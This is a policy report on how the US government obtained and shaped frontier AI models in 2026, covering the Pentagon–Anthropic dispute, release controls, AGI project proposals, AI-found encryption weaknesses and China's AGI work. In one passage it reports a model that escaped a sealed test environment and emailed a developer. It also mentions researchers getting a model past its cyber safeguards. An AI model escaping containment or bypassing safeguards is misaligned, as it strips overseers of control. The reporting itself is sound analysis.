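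Mazol probably meant access for ordinary staff, since specialists were already using some models in classified work. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stanley had talked in the summer about moving GenAI.mil itself to higher classification levels. Lauren Kahn, a researcher who used to advise the Pentagon on new technology, called the May agreements "long overdue" in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* and said they would give Pentagon users the capabilities that civilians already have in everyday life. Her comment fits poorly with the idea that the military is years ahead of civilians, although she was talking about the bulk of the department and not its most secret offices.

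### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was missing from the May list because the Pentagon had blacklisted it. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to two, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Talks broke down in February 2026. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label the government usually keeps for foreign adversaries, and signed the formal determination four days later, on 3 March. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems one day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

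The government issued its two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer summarizes the results in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California struck down one designation, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but other federal agencies can still buy it.

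The Washington judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The company's control over the model worried them. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the government version of Claude once it was running on government systems, but the judges found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could send out updates.

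Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request. They argued that the Pentagon had made its decision before finding reasons for it, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant one because it has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

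The dispute suggests that the military has no model of its own as good as its suppliers', since having one would have given it less reason to fight over the terms of a contract. After the dispute with its first supplier of classified AI, it signed up eight other companies. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the lesson was that relying on any one partner was irresponsible, but he did not say that the department could do without partners. A small agency could still have such a model and keep it secret from the rest of the military, as GCHQ did with its mathematics. The dispute also gives the government a new motive to train its own model, because nobody outside the government could change it.

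### Access, adaptation and independent training

There is strong public evidence that governments use companies' models unmodified, only thin evidence that they train those models further on their own data, and almost no evidence that they train new models from scratch.

Official announcements, court rulings and the companies' own statements confirm that the US government has access to company models, including on classified networks. It gets some of that access before the models are released. In May, Breaking Defense repeated reports that the NSA was using Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model, despite the administration's attempt to ban Anthropic from government work. The NSA has also dealt with AI laboratories over encryption weaknesses that their unreleased models found.

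Training companies' models on secret data was still a plan when it became public in March 2026. According to The Decoder, which cites a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the Pentagon would put a copy of a company's model in an accredited data centre and train it there on classified material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Officials wanted to try the method first on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

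Until then, company models on classified networks could read secret documents but could not be trained on them. Unlike reading a document to answer a question, training changes a model's weights, so the model retains some of the documents' content for later answers. This could make it much better at recognising a particular type of missile launcher, for example. It also means the model itself must be kept secret, because someone could extract the information from it. No public source confirms that this training has begun. If it has, the government may have versions of commercial models that are better than anything on sale at a few military tasks, and the public would have no way to test them.

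The only public evidence of independent training is the "homebrew" models that Mazol mentioned, and he brought them up to show how far the department had come since. In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank that wants the government to do more, complained in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* that the United States had no explicitly named national AGI programme. Stanley's remarks in September 2026 are also evidence against a large hidden effort. He said that the department lacked the compute even to run the AI it was already adopting, and that it needed to choose smaller models suited to each task. He may not know about every secret programme, and an official who did know would be unlikely to announce it. But if the government had a huge secret stock of chips, it would be withholding it while its own AI office ran short.

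### How long the military waits

The military lag depends very much on which part of the government one measures.

| Capability | Available to the public | In government hands | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | May 2025, weights delivered to Los Alamos | About two to six weeks later |
| Mythos family | 9 June 2026, with extra safeguards | By 1 May 2026, reported use at the NSA | At least five weeks earlier |
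| A general chatbot for all military staff | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | December 2025, unclassified work only | About three years later |
| The same on the secret network | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | Still planned in September 2026 | Almost four years and counting |

The o3 figure is the best available estimate for a single model on a classified network, but it is probably too short because it only runs until the weights arrived. Los Alamos would still have had to install and test the model. The laboratory also belongs to the Department of Energy, so its speed is weak evidence of how quickly the armed forces move.

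The NSA had access to Mythos before the public did, but this was not a secret lead, because a number of large businesses had early access too. *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave the model to an initial group of about 20 organisations and later to about 150, including banks, software firms and communications companies.

Ordinary military staff got new models late for the same reasons that held back electronics in the 1990s. A model for GenAI.mil has to pass security tests involving the NSA and the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the military's networks. OpenAI announced in mid-June 2026 that ChatGPT would join the platform in July, but it arrived on August 31. Classified networks require further approvals and sometimes physical delivery, as at Los Alamos. By the time a model is approved and delivered, the company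 may well have released a better one.

### How the government gained a say over private models

The government buys models from the companies, and in 2026 it also began to influence which models they could offer to anyone else.

This began on 7 April, when Anthropic announced a preview of Mythos, a model far better than earlier ones at finding unknown flaws in software. In the company's tests, it found weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. In one test, staff asked it to try to escape from a sealed-off computer environment, and it got out and emailed one of its developers to tell him. Anthropic decided not to release the preview to the public, and worked with the government because of the danger to American infrastructure.

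On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of the most capable models. Agencies develop classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and a developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Three days later Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which makes it policy to speed up the development and use of AI for national security. He directed the FBI and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier companies, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*.

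On 9 June Anthropic released two descendants of the preview, Mythos 5 to selected organisations and Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 had safeguards that blocked risky requests or handed them to an older model. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone.

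The government did not publicly identify a specific threat. The order followed reports that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to do cybersecurity work that its safeguards should have prevented. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders said the same in an open letter. An anonymous White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after officials had spent hours begging the company to cooperate. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* gives this account and argues that export controls were the wrong tool because they normally restrict particular uses of a technology, such as building a weapon, whereas the Commerce Department had switched off a whole service.

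Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after nineteen days. In return, it had agreed to look actively for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations.

By then OpenAI had changed its plans too. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release.

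Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though he acknowledges that no single step creates one. The government now sets the standards a model must meet, decides who gets it early and approves its release date, and after what happened to Anthropic, a company can hardly treat a request as optional. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) adds that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The administration has refused to publish the framework. The journalist Timothy B. Lee had reached the same conclusion about licensing in June, in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026).

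Conner's description fits the summer of 2026 well in practice, although it is formally wrong because the order rules out licensing and OpenAI agreed to what the government asked. A company that needs an official's approval to launch a product, and has just seen a rival lose two products overnight, is in much the same position as one that needs a licence. The main difference is that a licensing law would include published criteria and a right of appeal. Before the government used export controls, Heath (2026) made a related criticism in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, arguing that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. Conner accepts that another administration might legitimately have restricted Mythos. He wants Congress to provide for temporary restrictions that companies can challenge in court.

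This power matters more to who is secretly ahead than any laboratory the government is known to run. Early access of up to 30 days only lets officials share the company's existing secret lead. But if the government can keep a model from the public while its own agencies use it, they can stay ahead for longer without training anything. Their advantage would last until someone else released a similar model. The government cannot prevent that everywhere, because it has no authority over foreign developers and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

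### The proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that Congress set up to study relations with China, urged the government to go much further. Its top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also outdo the sharpest human minds at every task (Washington Times, 2024).

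The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign broad, multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The secretary of defence would make the effort a national priority. Despite the name, the commission did not propose a secret city of government scientists. Commissioner Michael Kuiken argued that if China reached AGI first, the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage".

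The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, proposed several such programmes at once. It reasoned that the pursuit of AGI, unlike the space race, does not depend purely on hardware, so the country could try different approaches in parallel. One programme would be a large computing cluster, commanded by a general, on a military base near Washington, where building permits are quicker to get. It also pointed to two Chinese state-backed institutes that openly pursue AGI, and argued that China was better organised for the contest although American models were ahead.

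Security is another argument for a government project. Companies may be unable to protect their model weights from a determined foreign state without government help, according to a RAND Corporation study cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development, but warns that a careless project could damage national security more than leaving the work to companies. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that an AI more capable than people does what they intend, and a project meant to win a race has a strong incentive not to pause to solve that problem. Rival states might threaten or sabotage the project, and people inside it might use AGI to seize power. She therefore recommends that Congress create an expert board with the legal authority to block the training of new models,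 and that technical staff as well as leaders be able to trigger an emergency pause.

Kuiken's argument depends on the first country's lead being permanent, which he asserted but did not show. The American lead in the atomic bomb lasted about four years. Supporters of a crash programme could answer that AGI might speed up its own improvement and so widen the gap, which a bomb cannot do. They would still have to explain why a government programme would reach AGI sooner than companies that are already spending vast sums on it.

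Congress has not created the programme, at least not publicly. The Genesis Mission is a different effort, to speed up science with AI.

### A forecast of 34 percent

*The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour online workshop held in 2025 on how likely a government project is to reach artificial general intelligence first. The participants were six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy, some of whom had worked for the CIA, the Defense Department or AI companies.

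The researchers used the term AIR-10 instead of AGI, and defined it as a system that makes leading research teams ten times faster at improving AI algorithms. In principle, one could test a system by giving some teams ten weeks without any AI from after 2022 and others one week with the new system. It would qualify if judges who did not know which teams had used it found the results equally good. The researchers counted a project as "USG-led" (led by the US government) only if the government both decided when to start and stop developing the model and acquired the finished model to use as it wished.

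The participants had to "imagine that AIR-10 is first developed in the US by December 31st, 2035" and estimate "the probability that this system is built and acquired via a USG-led project". Their average answer was 34%, with the policy experts averaging 40% and the forecasters 28%. Each participant also gave a range that they were 90% confident would contain the answer of an ideal forecaster with all the available information. On average, those ranges ran from 11% to 61%.

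| Form of government project | Average probability |
|---|---|
| A consortium of several laboratories | 14% |
| A contract with one private company | 9% |
| A government laboratory | 4% |
| A company nationalised during the work | 4% |
| A company legally compelled to build the system | 3% |

People who suspect that a secret state laboratory will build AGI mostly have the third row in mind. Four participants argued against it, saying that government laboratories are far behind in compute and especially in talent. On average, participants put the chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a government-led project at 46%. Multiplying the two averages gives roughly 16% for a military or intelligence project reaching AIR-10 first. The workshop did not ask whether such a project would be secret.

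The participants had some historical reason to give higher estimates. The researchers showed them 35 past American innovations in five overlapping groups. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of the notable AI developments, and a simple model that weighted all five groups equally gave 59%. Most participants then raised their estimates, but the final answers stayed close to the first ones. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability that a government project would develop "transformative AI" was only 13%, though that question used different definitions. With only eleven participants, wide ranges and little agreement, the 34% is best read as a sign that informed people found a government-led project quite possible but less likely than a private one.

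The definition also excludes buying a model that a company has already built, which is how the government has obtained its frontier models so far. If a company builds AIR-10 and the Pentagon buys it a week later, the answer to the workshop's question is no. The answer is also no if a law requires the company to hand over a copy, or if the president only has the power to halt the training. Three participants expected the government to acquire such a system only after someone else had built it.

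Events since the workshop have moved the estimate in both directions. Participants thought the political climate was against coercing companies. The export controls of June 2026 make that reason look weaker, although making a company withdraw a product is much milder than forcing it to build one. But four participants doubted that the government could organise a project before companies reached AIR-10, and no such project has publicly begun, so the government now has less time.

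## Encryption weaknesses found by unreleased company models in 2026

In 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic testing their companies' unreleased AI models found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government privately, and the public heard about it only in December. GCHQ had once made cryptographic discoveries without academics knowing, but this time intelligence agencies learned of the discoveries from the companies that made them.

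The official statements are short and leave out the dates, the methods and the names of the affected algorithms. Reporters have filled some of the gaps with accounts from anonymous sources, but outsiders cannot check these accounts.

### From private reports to public warnings

The earliest part of the story rests entirely on unnamed sources. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began private talks in the summer with the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that tests AI models. The companies told them they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken any encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. It is unclear whether they meant compute to search for a better method or to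 run one they already had.

VandeHei writes that the government then asked the companies to pause this work, and that some intelligence officials feared China might steal it. The New York Times had already reported such a request, also from unnamed sources. According to Faisal's summary of that report, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), the NSA asked the two companies some weeks before December to stop their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. The two reports agree, but they may rely on the same sources. The NSA did not immediately respond when the news agency AFP contacted it, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

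Nobody outside the companies knows whether they complied. Faisal also relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, gave his researchers a similar order in mid-November. Chen reportedly told them to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". But AFP took a later statement by the companies as a sign that they were still running encryption tests. Both could be true, since a company can stop looking for new attacks and still test, before releasing a model, whether it could find one.

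In the first official statement, on 2 December, the NSA, the White House's cyber office and CISA, the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity, jointly announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They did not name the companies or the algorithms. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on the same day the NSA urged the owners and operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. Eight large technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly backed the advice.

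On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that there had been a discovery, which he called "new" and "valid". The NCSC is part of GCHQ, which heard about the discovery third-hand. The NCSC's American partner had told it through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer, and he referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

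OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December that they had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The Financial Times had reported their role two days earlier. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies had reported them promptly to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses.

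The American, British and company statements agree on the main points, but they are not independent. The American agencies relied on the companies, the British relied on the Americans, and the companies consulted the government about what to reveal. Whitehouse's word "valid" suggests that British experts had checked the mathematics, but he did not say so.

### Two discoveries that people confused

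On 30 November, two days before the government's warning, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two of the American post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on it. Unreleased Claude models had found a new way for a quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind both.

The published attack is theoretical. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of independent cryptographers, thinks the attack would take far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, assessed the results and remains confident in its post-quantum standards. Anthropic itself wrote that the work has no practical consequences for today's security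 systems but lowers long-term confidence in this kind of lattice.

| | Published on 30 November | Announced in December, still unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | Unreleased models at Anthropic | Unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, separately |
| Affects | Mathematics behind two post-quantum standards | Some cryptography now in use, but not the post-quantum standards |
| Needs a quantum computer | Yes | Undisclosed |
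| Method | Public | Secret |
| Independent reviewers | Cryptography Incident Review Group | None announced |

On 2 December it was unclear whether the NSA was warning about the published attack or something else. Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* connected the warning to the lattice research. The official advice also seemed odd, because it urged people to hurry towards standards whose mathematics Anthropic had just attacked. That advice makes sense only if the older methods are in more danger than the new ones. A day later, Whitehouse cleared up much of the confusion by calling the unpublished discovery "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice work, and the companies' statement confirmed that the two are unrelated.

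The advice to switch to the post-quantum standards also suggests that the weaknesses are in public-key methods, the family that Ellis and Cocks began, because those are the methods the standards replace. Outsiders can only guess at the details. Two people familiar with the disclosures told the Financial Times that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, a widely used version of Rivest, Shamir and Adleman's method. The NSA published a list of encryption methods for operators to find and remove, but Matishak and Martin point out that the list does not describe them as broken or weakened, and that the government had not approved any of them for its national security systems. In the same guidance, the NSA accepts RSA with a longer, 3,072-bit number as a stopgap, so it apparently does not expect RSA of that size to be broken soon.

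### How a threat can be significant but not immediate

On 2 December, the NSA endorsed two assessments that seem to conflict. According to the joint statement, recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use. The NSA's own release described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Because the NSA endorsed both, a disagreement between agencies cannot explain the difference.

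Engadget quotes the full sentence, in which the NSA called the AI discoveries a significant threat "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing". The NSA's release therefore covers both threats, while the joint statement assesses only the AI discoveries, which partly explains why the two differ.

A cipher can also have a weakness that nobody can yet use to read messages. Suppose that the best known attack on a cipher would take a very fast computer 11 trillion years, and someone finds a shortcut that reduces this to 40,000 years. These figures are invented, and the real ones are secret. Cryptographers would have good reason to worry, because others often improve on a first shortcut, but the messages would still be safe for the time being. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that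 AI had cracked modern encryption. The companies' statement two days later did not contradict the experts, although they had presumably not seen the unpublished findings.

The joint statement was for everyone, whereas the NSA's release was for people who run national security systems. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* explains that these systems handle intelligence, military command, weapons and classified information. Some of that information has to stay secret for decades, and the NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* gives the usual name for this practice, "Harvest Now Decrypt Later". A credit card number sent in 2026 will have expired by 2035, but a diplomat's message may still need to be secret, so the encryption used in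 2026 has to be strong enough to resist the methods a rival state could have in 2035.

Whitehouse's unqualified statement that there was "no immediate threat" counts against reading "immediate and widespread" very literally, as allowing for an immediate threat to a few targets. In favour of that reading, he evidently had states in mind, since he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security".

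Officials also had reason to sound calm because Bitcoin was falling and rumours were spreading that AI was about to solve P versus NP, a problem with implications for encryption. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statements of 5 December as an attempt to repair the damage from a chaotic week, and quotes an unnamed official assuring people that they did not need to hoard food.

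The organisations' actions are probably better evidence of the danger than their descriptions of it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which know the details, have moved their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems switching even earlier. This is expensive and disruptive, so they would be unlikely to do it for a remote danger. The NCSC, which knows at least something, has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, though Whitehouse stressed that the deadline was not optional. The organisations seem to expect the danger within years, and perhaps sooner than they used to.

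### How long the secret lasted

The secret lead and the disclosure delay both start on the date someone first found a weakness. The companies are withholding that date, saying only that it was "in recent months."

If a model found the first weakness at the beginning of June, the public learned of it six months later. The delay could be much shorter, because VandeHei dates only the start of the private talks to the summer. The companies may have begun by reporting rapid progress and found a specific weakness later. But the reported request to pause came some weeks before December, and the NSA presumably had something to worry about by then. A reasonable guess is therefore that the public learned the weaknesses existed between one and six months after they were found, though the method has still not been disclosed.

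Nobody has publicly announced the same results, so the secret lead has not ended. So far it has lasted at least as long as the disclosure delay, and it could last for years if the discovery required models and compute that few others have.

There are better reasons to expect a short lead. Two rival companies found weaknesses separately, apparently within months of each other, although they have not said whether these were the same weaknesses. If two laboratories could do it, a third probably can. The companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". Because of their announcement, every AI laboratory now knows that there are weaknesses to find and that a model can find them, which will have encouraged others to look. GCHQ's lead was safer because hardly anyone outside believed there was anything to find.

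### Did the agencies already have them?

The NSA may have known about the weaknesses before the companies did. Whitehouse called the discovery new, but he may have meant new to Britain or to the published literature. Faisal relays the New York Times' report that the NSA has spent recent months running its own AI-driven tests of cryptographic standards and has closely guarded the results.

The agency's reported behaviour does not show whether it already knew about the weakness. An agency would ask the discoverers to stop and limit access if it had just learned of a dangerous weakness and was alarmed, but also if it had been using the weakness for years to read foreign messages.

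The public warning is slightly more informative. An agency that relies on a weakness gives up that advantage by telling the world to abandon the affected methods, so the warning makes it less likely that the NSA had a valuable secret of this kind. But the secret would have lost much of its value anyway once two companies knew about the weaknesses and others might soon find them, and protecting American systems would have become more urgent than reading foreign communications.

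Even if the NSA did know, the case differs from GCHQ's. Two companies reached results in cryptography, historically the secret agencies' strongest field, with general models they had built for other purposes. The agencies could not rely on being the only ones with such knowledge for 16 years, as the NSA and IBM were with differential cryptanalysis.

### The gap between unreleased and public models

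Companies routinely have better models than the ones they sell. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an article by AI policy researchers Acharya and Delaney, argues that these unreleased models are the United States' greatest technological advantage and also a serious vulnerability. Leading models spend months inside a company before release. Acharya and Delaney approve of this delay because much of it goes into safety testing, but they worry about the commercial motive for keeping models private. A model that speeds up AI research is worth more to its maker as a private tool than as a product that competitors can buy. The gap between private and public models could therefore widen as models improve, and the public might never see some of the most important ones.

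The same article explains that a thief would prefer an unreleased model because stealing it would let a rival catch up at once, while stealing last year's product would still leave the rival behind. In 2024 RAND proposed five security levels for AI companies, ranging from one that stops hobby hackers to one that should stop the world's most capable attackers. In its documentation for Gemini 2.5, a 2025 model, Google claimed only the second-lowest level. Acharya and Delaney also fear that a model with hidden faults could pass those faults on to its successors if the company uses it to help train them. Outsiders cannot notice such faults in a model they never see.

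The encryption findings fit much of this argument, since a dangerous capability did appear first in models that the public could not use. The claim that policymakers cannot see what unreleased models can do was less accurate, because the companies chose to tell the government, apparently early.

The companies behind the encryption findings at first withheld both their models and information about what the models could do. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos preview from general release but disclosed its capabilities, so the public knew what to expect. Selected organisations were given access and could look for flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similar tool.

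Outsiders can seldom measure the gap, because companies rarely announce when they start using a model internally. A few dates give a rough idea.

| Model | Earliest known date | Public release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Finished training in August 2022 | March 2023 | About seven months |
| OpenAI's model for competition mathematics | In existence by August 2025 | Still months away at that time | Several months |
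| Mythos preview | Announced on 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5, a descendant with safeguards | At least nine weeks |

All three figures probably understate the gap. The Mythos count starts at the announcement, when Anthropic had already been testing the model, and ends with the release of a product whose safeguards blocked risky requests. The public therefore still lacked full access to Mythos's abilities after nine weeks, even before the government's export controls took Fable 5 offline for a time. The gap in ability also depends on how fast models are improving, and nine weeks in 2026 may have covered more progress than seven months did in 2022.

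Some of the delay may come from the government. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. He names no models or sources, and he clearly approves of the arrangement. Some of his cases may already be public, such as Fable 5, so it is unclear how much remains hidden.

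If VandeHei is right, the NSA can compare all the laboratories' unreleased models, while each laboratory knows only its own and has to guess about its rivals'. The agency could then know better than anyone who is ahead, without having trained a model itself.

### Whether to keep such findings secret

The strongest argument for secrecy is that repairs will take years. A software company can often fix an ordinary flaw within days and send customers the correction. But replacing a cryptographic method means changing it in browsers, banks, satellites and military radios, and Sabin notes that some equipment keeps the same protections for its whole working life. If the companies had published their methods in December, attackers could have started work long before most defenders had finished their repairs.

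New encryption also cannot protect messages that someone has already recorded. These stay safe only while nobody who holds them knows how to break the old encryption, and the longer that knowledge is kept secret, the fewer of them will still be worth reading. Acharya and Delaney give a more general reason for delay, which is that defenders can use a new model before attackers get it. They call the time between a capability's appearance in a laboratory and its public release an "adaptation buffer".

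Critics of secrecy can point to the confusion of that week in December, when even security experts struggled to judge the danger, and investors sold cryptocurrencies and bought shares in security firms based on hints. Security teams also have a practical complaint: an organisation with thousands of systems cannot decide well which to replace first if nobody tells it which algorithms are weak.

Secrecy may also fail to keep the findings from adversaries. The companies defended their testing by quoting the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The warning applies to withholding findings too. A foreign state could also steal them, as the Soviet Union stole atomic secrets, and would then know the weakness while most defenders did not.

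The NSA protects American communications and also breaks into foreign ones, so it has an interest both in repairing a weakness and in exploiting it. When the agency helps decide what companies disclose, trust is harder because outsiders cannot tell which interest prevailed.

The companies were probably right to withhold the method. Keeping the names of the affected algorithms from the people who have to replace them is harder to defend, although releasing the names would also show attackers where to look. Anthropic showed the lattice papers to outside cryptographers before publishing them, and the cryptographers then told the public how serious the attack was. A similar panel could partly solve the problem by examining the secret findings in confidence and publishing only its judgement of how urgent the danger is.

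## China: state plans, private companies and an uncertain distance from the frontier

OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models to themselves for months, while several leading Chinese companies let anyone download theirs. Outsiders can test those Chinese models directly, but their 2026 estimates of how far China is behind still ranged from about two to eight months. China specialists also disagree about whether the Chinese government is trying to reach AGI at all.

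### Who in China is trying to build AGI

DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models startled Washington in early 2025, is the best-known Chinese company pursuing AGI. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds the same goal at other Chinese companies and at state institutes. Alibaba, the online retailer, also talks about AGI, according to Chan's testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026). Zhipu, now also called Z.ai, is pursuing AGI too, and makes the GLM models. Its founders came from Tsinghua University in Beijing, as did those of Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models.

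These companies depend heavily on private money. Alibaba and Tencent back Moonshot, which was reportedly seeking $2 billion in mid-2026 at a valuation of about $30 billion (Chen, 2026, *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*). Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) estimates that the central government spends several billion dollars a year on AI research, but with low confidence because Chinese budgets are opaque. Funds that mix public and private capital invest about another $16 billion a year.

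Beijing has two state-backed institutes with similar names. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) built one of China's first very large language models in 2021. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) was founded in 2020. Its founding director, Zhu Songchun, used to be a professor in Los Angeles, where American defence agencies funded some of his research. He wants AI to do "big tasks" with "small data", the reverse of training a model on most of the internet. Hannas and colleagues count BIGAI and its partner universities as one of China's two largest state-funded AGI groups. The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA) leads the other.

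### The Wuhan programme

Both groups are trying out their ideas in Wuhan, a large inland city. In May 2021, CASIA, the electronics company Huawei and a local development zone announced a platform for bringing AI into the city's factories, laboratories and shops. In November 2022, Peking University set up an institute in the same zone, with Zhu as chief scientist, to build what it calls a large-scale social simulator.

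A large language model learns mostly by predicting the next word in a fixed body of text. Zhu thinks general intelligence also requires "embodiment", which means that a system acts in a real or simulated environment and learns from the results. The simulator contains a virtual society of millions of people, which its developers base on data about individuals, groups and public services. Officials could use it to test a policy before applying it to the city, or to monitor how people move around. The developers also give the AI values, including the Communist Party's priorities, that are meant to motivate it to explore. They hope that by running more and more of a real city, the AI will learn things it could not learn from text.

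The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main research funder, included simulations of this kind in its January 2025 guide for AGI research. This is good evidence that the state supports the idea, but the evidence that it works is much weaker and consists mostly of statements by the project's leaders at forums and in the Chinese press. Zhu's colleague Wu Zhiqiang said in June 2024 that the basic platform was finished, but it may be no closer to AGI than a good traffic model is.

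The computing centre behind the first project is also modest. By September 2024 it could perform 400 million billion operations a second. The research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek needed about 4 trillion trillion operations to train its R1 model. The Wuhan centre would need about four months to perform that many at its full rated speed, which no centre sustains. Training OpenAI's GPT-5 there would take more than five years, based on Epoch AI's more speculative estimate for that model. All of Wuhan's computing centres together were due to reach 75 times this capacity in 2025, but thousands of companies and researchers share them.

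### What the Chinese military uses

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between the civilian economy and the armed forces. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the 2010s. It is meant to let the People's Liberation Army (PLA) use what civilian laboratories develop, so American officials tend to treat capable Chinese companies as possible military suppliers.

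Some of this sharing is visible. Wuhan's supercomputing centre, next door to the AI centre, serves national defence as well as genome research. Recorded Future found that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted nine papers from an academy of a state-owned missile maker between 2021 and 2024. Tsinghua University had 643 accepted over the same period. The missile maker may do more research than it publishes, but on this evidence it is a minor contributor to the field.

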